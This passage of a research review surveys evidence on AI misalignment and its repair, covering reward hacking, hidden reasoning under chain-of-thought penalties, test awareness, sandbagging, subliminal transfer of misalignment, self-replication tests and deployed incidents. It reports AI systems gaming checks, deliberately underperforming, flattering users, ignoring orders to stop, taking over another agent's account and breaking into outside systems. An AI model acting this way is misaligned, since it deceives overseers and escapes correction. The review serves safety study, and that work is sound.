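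Learning to cheat in one way can also make a model cheat in others. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a model whose rate of flattery rose from 36% to 59% after it learned only to game coding tasks. The researchers also trained detectors on one kind of cheating and tested them on others. A detector trained on flattery was fairly good at spotting answers padded to look better, but detectors trained on code and tested on other kinds of cheating, or the reverse, did little better than chance. A developer who repairs only the failures a detector flags could easily miss related ones.

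Penalising a model's reasoning is riskier than penalising its actions. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used the chain of thought to detect a model cheating on coding tasks, then tried penalising it for thinking about cheating. Under strong pressure, the model often kept cheating but stopped writing down its intention to. The penalty had removed the evidence developers used to find the failure. This is the clearest experimental example of what Christiano feared, and it explains why developers try to keep the chain of thought out of training.

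Fixing a visible failure doesn't always remove it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report discusses training in which grading put considerable pressure on the chain of thought. This makes clean reasoning less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that a model has learned to hide anything.

### Models that recognise tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI for deception, tried to train models not to pursue hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. The models learned to consider a set of principles against scheming before they acted. Quartz reports that covert actions fell by a factor of 30. But the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may partly explain why they behaved better.

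This awareness can also grow without safety training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) examined earlier stages of o3. During reinforcement learning meant only to make the model more capable, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which it wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also increasingly reasoned about how someone would grade or monitor its work, which the researchers call *metagaming*. Such reasoning is useful in training whatever a model's aims are, so more training may well produce more of it.

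They then compared o3 before its alignment training with the version OpenAI released. In one scenario, the model faced pressure to falsify a log in which it had recorded values over a permitted limit. Misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about being graded.

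The same training increased deliberate underperformance and other misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8% in a different test, a quiz where the model learned that high scores would prevent its release. Reasoning about grading rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. A developer who measured only log falsification would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

Researchers can look for concealed dependence on test awareness by changing the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic identified internal features that had become stronger during alignment training, including one associated with fake or suspicious content, and weakened them. The model then mentioned being in a test less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on suspecting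 a test. (The evidence isn't conclusive, because a feature that responds to suspicious content might also help a model notice that a request is improper.)

Models now recognise tests so often that some checks cannot be done at all. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic on its decision not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios involving blackmail and attempted murder. The model recognised the scenarios so often that the company did not trust its behaviour in them to be representative. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator who declined for the same reason to give any verdict on a leading model's alignment.

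Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model did better than its predecessor on most alignment measures and said significantly more often that it was being tested. The company's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from the same month, added that such awareness sometimes went unstated. When alignment scores and test awareness rise together, a developer cannot easily tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use.

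An overall rate of awareness is also a crude measure. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that the effect of awareness depends on what a model thinks the test is for, and that models are more likely to comply with a prompt if they think it tests their abilities. Reducing every mention of testing could therefore make a score look more trustworthy without making it more accurate. o3's successors seldom mention testing in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's internal coding agents and in about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. Those figures count only reasoning that the models wrote down.

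### How to tell a repair from suppression

Suppose developers discover ten related ways in which a model cheats. They can train it against seven and test it on the other three to see whether the repair reached whatever the ten have in common. They would learn very little by training and testing on all ten. To rule out the problems described above, they would also need to test the model in situations that resemble the original training, make it less likely to suspect a test, and repeat the tests after further training. Misbehaviour at any stage would show that the repair was incomplete. A model that passed every stage could still have a trigger that nobody thought of, but suppression alone would be a much less likely explanation.

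Nobody has published a complete test of this kind on a leading model. OpenAI came closest after the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, when it built a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted scope. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

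The fall from 48% to zero is large, but its significance depends on whether OpenAI had trained Astra on anything similar. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and how its trap for cheating models related to the training and to the incident. It also added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". In about half the runs of the trap, Astra's chain of thought included discussion of how its work would be graded, so it may have suspected what the test was for.

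A model could also hide what it can do. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra covertly underperformed, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring there, said he was very worried that Astra was sabotaging safety-related tasks it disliked. That is one researcher's suspicion, but it matters for repair because developers increasingly use models to help find and fix other models' failures.

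Some repairs change the training environment as well as the model. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that MiMo, a Chinese model, sometimes handled tasks that required fixing software faults by downloading a newer version of the software and copying the published fix. Its developers added training examples made from such cases and set another agent to search the training environments for loopholes. They closed the loopholes it found and repeated the search until it could find none. Closing loopholes addresses a real cause, because training can't reward cheating that is no longer possible. It doesn't show what the model would do if it met a new loophole after release, which a test like OpenAI's tries to find out.

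### Older models under newer tests

Developers can also check past repairs by running newer tests on older models. Anthropic audits its models with Petri, an automated tool in which AI models probe and score another model's behaviour. Its new system cards usually include several older models for comparison. EleutherAI compared individual models' scores from one card to the next and found that their scores for misaligned behaviour tended to rise. The models had not changed, so the newer audits either found misbehaviour that earlier ones had missed or scored the same behaviour more harshly.

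The data cannot separate those explanations cleanly, because Anthropic changed both the version of Petri and the judge model between cards. EleutherAI also had to read the scores from bar charts, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 10. A human review of the newly flagged behaviour would help by showing whether the original auditors would have called it misbehaviour had they seen it.

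EleutherAI based its four-month halving time for known misbehaviour on comparisons of successive models on the same version of the audit, in which newer models generally scored better. Developers therefore seem to be removing, or at least suppressing, the failures they test for. But Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as a slight regression in overall misaligned behaviour. And if each new audit also finds more misbehaviour in the old models, their original scores understated it.

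Betley and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned if the training requests explained that the code was for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and got the same result on the standard questions. But when they reworded the questions to mention preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o showed hardly any effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

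EleutherAI's proposal to keep re-examining older models depends on developers preserving those models, along with the audits and working environments. It would give an answer only once newer audits had stopped finding anything new, and by then the old model might have helped to build its successors. A model good enough at hiding its failures could also make the search appear complete when it wasn't.

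### What planted failures show about natural ones

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted failures because, with natural ones, researchers often don't know how much misbehaviour there is and can't easily isolate its cause. Experiments with planted failures can show that a particular repair can leave a hidden trigger behind, but not how often repairs of natural failures do so.

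Planted failures may also be easier to remove than natural ones. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI pointed out that their misaligned models had received only a short period of bad training, which made the change unusually easy to find. The short training may also have made the change unusually easy to reverse. A habit acquired over months of reinforcement learning could be more closely tied to the skills that developers want to keep.

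In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text linked to the internal features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories of villains and domination. Training on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial questions and answers based on the same stories did. Accidental exposure to dark material may therefore be less dangerous than the experiments with artificial data suggest.

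How researchers plant a failure in a model can affect what they conclude. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) planted demographic biases in models that reason about medical cases. Training a model to prefer one answer over another changed it less than training it to imitate biased answers. They recommend checking that the model's general abilities remain intact and that its reasoning and internal activity remain natural. Otherwise, a method tested on the model might succeed only because the planting left obvious traces.

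The study by He and colleagues also covered a failure that the researchers had not trained into the model. Before any training to cheat, GPT-OSS-20B already switched to the wrong answer after 26% of the misleading hints. Imitation, reinforcement learning and PEARL all brought the rate below that, to between 2% and 7%, on questions the model had not seen during the repair, so they reduced the original weakness as well as the one the researchers added. However, the test used the same four kinds of hints that the model had practised on.

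## Evidence on whether failures are shared and spread between systems

The experiments on repair mostly dealt with one model at a time. A failure in one system can become a large one if many systems share the same flaw and fail together when conditions change, or if one system passes its flaw to others. Christiano's cascade assumes a shared flaw. Researchers have measured shared errors fairly often, but most evidence on how flaws spread comes from the laboratory.

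### Hubinger's argument about similar systems

In 2020 Evan Hubinger, who later led the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, argued that the first very capable AI systems will probably be very similar. Training such a system costs far more than running it, so its owner will run many copies, and most organisations will find it cheaper to buy access than to train their own. Rivals who train their own will copy a proven method because a failed attempt would be so expensive. Once developers use the first systems to build the next ones, the new systems are likely to inherit the old ones' aims.

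If so, Hubinger argued, the systems in use at a given time will be nearly all aligned or nearly all misaligned. Warning shots for deception then become less likely. A deceptive system that expects developers to replace it loses little by waiting if its replacement would share its aims, and all the deceptive systems could then act at once.

Rohin Shah also expected AI systems to be about equally well aligned, but only because people would work to align them. He didn't think shared algorithms would be enough, because companies fine-tune their systems (train them further) for different tasks, which could affect how well aligned they are. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning mostly determines which task a capable model does, without changing whether it is really trying to do what people want. The later experiments on emergent misalignment favour Shah on this point, since fine-tuning GPT-4o on a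 few thousand examples of insecure code changed how it behaved in general.

Shah also thought that most kinds of warning would still be possible even if all systems were alike. People could catch a deceptive system that planned badly, and researchers could demonstrate deception in a laboratory. He and Hubinger partly meant different things by a warning, because Hubinger counted only obvious harm from a model in use. Shah guessed a 60% chance of a warning shot that did major damage and a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. He assumed that capabilities would grow gradually and that developers would not have solved the problem by the time AI could do such things.

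### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models tested on harder questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

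Newer studies find the same pattern in other kinds of work. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models and reported an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two strong models from different companies had more correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. A customer who buys from several leading developers may therefore get less protection than the number of suppliers suggests.

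The similarity may be growing. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found about three times as much agreement beyond chance between two 2026 models as between two 2024 models. But the older models in the sample were mostly open, while the newer ones were mostly closed and included several of the strongest available. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from age.

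A good objection to all such figures is that systems may fail the same questions because those questions are hard, rather than because the systems learned from the same flawed material. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Much of the correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

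However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a question can look hard only because all the models share a misconception about it. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found hardly any excess agreement, but it appeared once they added other companies' models. They could not tell whether the models were independent or the whole sample was too uniform to reveal the problem. Whether the cause is a shared misconception or a hard question, the models fail on the same questions. The cause matters more for the remedy, because a different model would help with a shared misconception but perhaps not with a question that is hard for every model.

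Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard calculation from the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

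All of this evidence is about competence, so it doesn't show that models from different companies have the same aims, as Hubinger expected they would. A closer test would be whether they cheat or deceive in the same situations.

### Safeguards with a common weakness

Shared errors are especially dangerous when one model is used to check another. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models, because a judge accepts wrong answers that it would also have given.

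Suppose a developer has five safeguards, each of which misses 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, all five miss the same action once in 100,000 cases (0.1⁵). Now suppose that half of each safeguard's failures come from a common cause that disables all five. All five then fail together in about 5% of cases, which is 5,000 times as often. Independent failures add less than one in a million to that probability. A sixth safeguard with the same weakness would therefore barely reduce the risk, whereas making the common cause half as frequent would halve it.

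In this example, the failures of any two safeguards have a correlation of about 0.47. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured a similar average correlation, 0.42, between leading models from different providers when they judged which of two answers was better. But Chen proves that correlations between pairs don't determine how often everything fails together. If dangerous actions varied smoothly in how hard they were to catch, with no single cause disabling every safeguard, the same failure rate and correlation could give one joint failure in 46 (assuming that the difficulty follows a beta distribution). A developer who wants to know the joint failure rate therefore has to test the safeguards together.

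Dung and Mai asked which alignment techniques might have such a common cause. They considered seven techniques and seven conditions that could defeat them.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers | Sudden or extreme capability; early deception; emergent misalignment; work as hard to check as to do; bad generalisation from training |
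| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion between AI systems |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue before a human judge | Sudden or extreme capability; collusion; emergent misalignment; work as hard to check as to do; bad generalisation; perhaps high cost |
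| Representation engineering | Developers alter the model's internal activity | Early deception; bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A proposed system explains and predicts but does not act | High cost; perhaps extreme capability and collusion |
| Iterated amplification | People split tasks into parts for weaker AI systems, then train a stronger one on the results | High cost; bad generalisation |

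The first three techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies train models now, but they share five weaknesses, so using all three adds less protection than it appears to. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only weakness they clearly share is that a model may behave well in training and badly elsewhere. But nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading general-purpose model.

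Dung and Mai base their analysis on theory and judgement. An entry in their table means only that the chance of failure is not negligible, so the entries can't supply the percentages that the worked example needs. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the original table indicates that iterated amplification isn't prone to deception or collusion, but the accompanying text says it is prone to both. Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring and testing, which might fail under different conditions from training.

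### Traits that pass through training data

In *subliminal learning*, one model passes a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the original experiments, in which Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that mentioned the animal and trained a "student" model on the rest. The student acquired the same preference. The numbers looked ordinary, so reading the data more carefully would not have revealed the preference.

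Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student started from the same base model, but not when their base models had been created independently. Their explanation was that two copies of a model begin with identical weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated subject, pushes the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved.

Later work weakened this condition without removing it. Tang and colleagues trained many small models on number lists and counted the students whose preference exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same model, 97% did, and their preference typically rose by 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and had seen their original training data in a different order, 19% did, and the typical rise was less than one point. (One student still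 rose by 61 points.)

Pairs of identical models had no consistent advantage over pairs of different models under another method, in which the student writes its own text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next word. In one version of this method, much of the effect came from the teacher's probabilities for animal names, so the signal was easier to explain than in the lists of numbers. Developers increasingly use this kind of training.

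In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found subliminal learning when they trained a small add-on to the model (a common shortcut called LoRA), but not when they retrained all the weights. The effect also largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions changed between training and testing. Tang and colleagues did find it when retraining all the weights of a different and much smaller model, so LoRA isn't necessary. These studies suggest that subliminal learning is real but depends heavily on the details of training.

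Misalignment can pass between models in the same way as a fondness for owls. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models to respond badly in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Student models that began as copies of the original, well-behaved model then learned from these teachers on harmless requests and became misaligned too. This happened even when the students wrote all the text themselves and the teacher only scored it. Training on good examples from almost any area brought the misalignment close to zero, but given the earlier experiments with hidden triggers, this doesn't prove that the repair was complete.

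These results bear on how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself, which EleutherAI could only guess. They show that a misaligned model can pass its misalignment to a successor without planning to, but not how often this happens in a company's full training process, where the data comes from many sources and later training may undo the effect.

### Replication and influence between agents

An AI system could also spread by copying itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from RepliBench, which tests the abilities this would require. On 11 of its 20 tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computing power than at setting up copies and keeping them running. The institute judged at the time that models were unlikely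 to succeed in real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to copy itself without instructions.

In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested whether AI models could carry out the whole process of copying a model. The closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI have no access to their own weights, so they copied Qwen, an open-weight model. Anthropic's best model succeeded in 81% of attempts and OpenAI's best in 33%. The best model a year earlier had succeeded in 6%. Qwen models copying themselves succeeded in between 6% and 33% of attempts. A successful copy could then make another.

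The researchers had told the models to replicate and given them deliberately vulnerable targets. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes outside experts who pointed out that moving files as large as a model's weights would attract attention on a monitored network, and that the largest models need more computing power than most machines have. The immediate concern is therefore open-weight models small enough to run on ordinary servers. Keeping a closed model's weights secure blocks this kind of spread.

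In one demonstration, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, an agent took about 50 minutes per successful copy. Growth also depends on how many suitable machines the copies can find and how soon people remove them, so a population of such agents would not necessarily double every 50 minutes. Suppose each copy finds one suitable machine, succeeds in copying itself a third of the time, and is removed after a day. A hundred copies would then leave about 33 successors, and the population would die out. If each copy instead found four such machines, a hundred would leave about 133, and the population would grow.

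Agents can influence one another without copying anything. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ashery and colleagues in which groups of interacting language models settled on shared conventions with no central coordination. It also cites a study in which models kept making similar choices even when they would have earned more by differing, whereas people in the same games did differ. But a shared convention is very different from a shared goal, and neither result shows that a misaligned agent can make others misaligned. The best evidence that agents can draw one another into misconduct is from outside the laboratory, where OpenAI's agents recruited one another in July 2026.

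### Diversity, isolation and slower turnover

Using more varied models should help against both routes, but variety can be hard to obtain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a few models already support services in health care, finance and education, so one fault could affect all of them. Switching to another leading company's models may not provide much independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading and open-weight judges, but the open-weight judges were less accurate on the same test.

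Less accurate models can still be useful as alarms. On a test described in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. Even when most of the models share a mistake and the vote fails, one different answer is enough to raise an alarm. A developer could therefore send an action to a person for review whenever the models disagree, though this would produce many false alarms.

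Isolation makes it harder for a failure to spread by copying or persuasion, because a running agent that can't message other agents or reach outside machines has few ways to pass it on. Isolation doesn't fix flaws the agents already share or stop a trait from passing through training data. Inspecting the data isn't enough to prevent that, so developers would need to know which models produced or graded it and whether those models were misaligned.

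The value of slower turnover is less clear. In EleutherAI's model, it delays misalignment but does not lower its final level. In practice, a longer interval would give investigators a better chance of finding a failure before the flawed model helps train its successor. But it also keeps a flawed model in use for longer, so it helps only if people use the extra time to look for problems and can withdraw the model when they find one.

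Nobody has measured how many new misaligned systems each existing one produces in real use before people correct it, which is the number that would settle how dangerous the second route is. To estimate it, developers would have to trace each case of misbehaviour back to its source, much as epidemiologists trace infections. That would be difficult because shared flaws and spreading ones can look the same. If two agents begin to cheat in the same week, one may have influenced the other, in which case isolating the first would help. But both may have had the fault from the start, and then the developer would have to withdraw every copy of the model.

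## The record of failures in deployed AI systems

Companies have corrected several failures in public chatbots within days of noticing them. It is harder to say how often AI agents fail, because most work on private computers and outsiders mainly see what users or companies choose to publish.

### Three chatbots that companies corrected

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users. The chatbot, known internally as Sydney, ran on an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4. Within days it had threatened several users and told a New York Times reporter to leave his wife for it. On 17 February, Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges, explaining that long conversations could confuse the model and that the model tended to copy the tone of the questions.

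The cap worked because the strangest behaviour usually came late in long conversations, but it did not remove the underlying tendency. Microsoft later relaxed the cap, and a year after the launch users could still coax the chatbot's successor, Copilot, into demanding their worship. Microsoft never published a full account of the cause. Measured from the launch, detection took about a week. But a user had complained of Sydney's rudeness on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, during an earlier trial, so a warning was available almost three months before the cap.

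Christiano worried about what models learn from repairs, but the essayist Gwern Branwen objected that repeated patching taught people to laugh at Sydney. A chatbot that threatens its users sounds alarming in the abstract, but after a few patches it becomes an old joke, and the next such chatbot may seem like more of the same. This objection is hard to test because nobody knows how people would have reacted if Microsoft had left Sydney unpatched.

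OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025, and by Sunday it had recognised that the updated model was flattering users. It changed the chatbot's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because its measurements looked good and the users who tried it liked it.

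OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined to cause the flattery. One of them rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. This probably weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. OpenAI also added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over bad behaviour even when the measurements look good. OpenAI came closest of the three companies to repairing a root cause.

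OpenAI had trouble withdrawing GPT-4o for good. When it replaced the model with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users protested that it restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Many of those who protested missed the model's warmth. Users may resist a fix to an AI system because they like the behavior that needs fixing.

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began praising Hitler in public posts on the social network X in July 2025. xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions late on 7 July, and the company switched off Grok's replies about 16 hours later. xAI apologized and blamed old instructions that had come back into use. They told Grok not to fear offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering, so it echoed extremists. xAI removed those instructions and said the underlying model was not at fault.

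That explains the event fairly well, but not why xAI kept having such events. In May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to its instructions. The company promised stricter review of such changes and round-the-clock monitoring, but less than two months later another change to the instructions caused the Hitler posts. In November 2025, Grok claimed in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz had been for disinfection. These failures may have had different technical causes. If so, the common cause was probably how xAI tests and releases changes. Barrett and colleagues say investigators tend to leave this sort of weakness alone.

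All three companies ran their chatbots on their own servers, so they could change every user's chatbot at once. The behaviour was public, and strange or offensive enough that people shared it. OpenAI could restore an earlier model, and xAI could delete a few lines of text. Microsoft had no earlier version to restore, so it restricted how people could use its chatbot. None of the chatbots did anything to prevent the repair, so the three cases are weak evidence about systems that would try to prevent it.

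### Counting failures from public posts

The Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK AI Security Institute funds, looks for failures that users have posted online. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reports that the observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost double the number in June. Some AI systems reportedly imitated their users' writing to grant themselves permission. Most incidents did no significant harm, but the researchers said a growing share showed more severe deception.

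*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) is by researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank that runs the Observatory. They searched X for posts that mentioned AI along with words for deception or alarm, and that contained a screenshot or a link to a conversation. They found about 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap AI model discarded 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 then scored the rest from 0 to 9, and the researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

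| Score | What the post shows | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clear evidence, but partial, minor or open to some doubt | 516 |
| 6 | Strong evidence of limited misbehaviour, such as one unexpected action | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence of planned misbehaviour or notable concealment | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe or more clearly strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert misbehaviour | 0 |

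The scale mostly measures how convincing the evidence is, not how severe the harm was, so an agent that wipes a company's database through a misunderstanding can score lower than one that tells a small but deliberate lie. It also doesn't measure how hard the harm is to interrupt, which Stix and colleagues call persistence. To check the scoring, two experts rated 52 posts by hand. Claude's scores agreed with their consensus slightly better than the experts agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement).

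The only incident to score 8 involved an agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a free charting library that programmers download about 130 million times a month. When a maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its owner later released its instructions, which had not asked for anything like this.

Several less spectacular incidents bear more directly on whether people can correct a failure. The stakes were small, but in each case the agent's behavior interfered with someone's attempt to stop it. One agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop. Another lost access to a chat service and took over a different agent's account to keep posting. A third published malicious software packages, which its user could not remove because the agent had caused a login problem.

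Most of the harm was limited or easy to undo, largely because agents mainly worked on code and data, which people can often restore from backups. There were exceptions, such as when Google's coding tool Antigravity was told to clear a cache and erased a whole drive that held years of photographs. Shaffer Shane and colleagues point out that the worst losses may reflect incompetence rather than scheming. If a model misread its instructions, making it more capable might fix the problem, but if it ignored them on purpose, greater capability would make it more dangerous.

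### Why a count is not a failure rate

The July figure is less exceptional than it sounds. IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 306 incidents for July and 158 for June. The Observatory had found 319 in the 32 days to 12 March, about ten a day, the same rate as in July. The total for 2026 had reached 1,664 by late August. Subtracting June and July leaves 1,200, which averages 240 a month from January to May if none were from August, or about 180 if August had already matched July. The near doubling from June to July therefore reflects an unusually low count in June as much as a high one in July.

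The monthly count grew 4.9-fold between the first month of the study and the last. To check whether people were simply discussing the subject more, Shaffer Shane and colleagues also tracked the number of posts that passed the first screening, which grew only 1.7-fold. Increased discussion therefore leaves a factor of about 2.9 unexplained.

The 2.9-fold increase in incidents posted on X could mean that models misbehaved more often. But the number of incidents also depends on how many tasks people give to agents, how many failures they notice, and how many of those they post with evidence. Companies released several popular agents during those four months, including OpenClaw, which people can run on their own computers. If the amount of work people gave to agents also grew 2.9-fold, the failure rate need not have changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the work grew that much.

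Other counts are very different. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the AI Incident Database, which covers harm from AI of every kind, added 148 incidents from May to July 2026. The Observatory found three times as many in June and July alone. The database relies heavily on news reports, and journalists seldom write about an agent that deleted somebody's files. In *AI*, Parekh (2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. If the companies' records are that much larger, public counts could rise or fall with users' habits even when the real number does not change in the same way.

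To turn a count of failures into a rate, researchers need a denominator, ideally the number of tasks in which an agent could have misbehaved. Anthropic published something close to this in the summer of 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the company searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of outside organisations.

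Even this rate is hard to interpret, because it probably counts runs with no route to the internet, in which an agent couldn't have broken into an outside system. A configuration error gave some runs a route, and the rate among those must have been at least as high and was probably much higher. The review also shows that such failures can go unnoticed for months. The earliest of the six dated from April, and Anthropic began looking only after Hugging Face disclosed its own break-in in July.

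The most useful figures for deployed agents would be failures per million tasks, broken down by model, kind of work and level of access. Companies would also have to check a random sample of tasks with the same method every month, because otherwise a better detector would find more failures and make the model look worse. The Observatory can't supply these figures, but its posts show that some kinds of misbehaviour happen in ordinary use, and a sudden jump in such posts could help investigators decide where to look.

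### Inside the AI companies

Companies use their most capable agents internally before the public sees them, so internal failures may come earlier and matter more. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined this in a pilot study from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, giving METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

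According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs on its own without people knowing about it. But METR judged that agents fell well short of being able to withstand a determined effort to shut them down. In this report's terms, METR expected such a failure to be correctable in early 2026, as long as somebody noticed it.

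METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. It scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. The scoring tiers depend on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent, so they are more relevant to correction than the Observatory's scores. In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that might have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught all 44.

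That is encouraging, though an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR says it cannot rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report. And "could have caught" applies only if somebody is monitoring, and nobody was monitoring some of OpenAI's systems that summer.

The list does not show which company has the worst agents. METR took 21 of the cases from Anthropic's published system cards and only three from an OpenAI blog post. Another 18 came from METR's own tests of the companies' models, where it had picked the most interesting of more than 100 instances of cheating. Companies shared the last two anonymously. Anthropic appears so often largely because it published so much detail, and a company could reduce its number of cases by publishing less.

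### Telling a precursor from an isolated fault

Most of these incidents probably have no lasting importance. It is hard to pick out the few that are early signs of something worse, and two groups proposed ways to do this in 2026.

The Institute for Security and Technology borrowed its method from intelligence agencies, which draw up a list of signs that an attack is coming and then watch for them. Its February 2026 report lists seven signs of a coming loss of control:

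- scheming
- manipulation of people
- deception
- resistance to shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a goal that worked in training but is wrong in a new situation
- gradual drift away from aligned behaviour

People had already observed all seven signs by then, so an observer learns little from the mere presence of one. The Institute therefore adds warning levels based on how widespread and serious the signs are. At Level 1, the signs appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 covers several incidents that show a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, attempts at correction no longer work.

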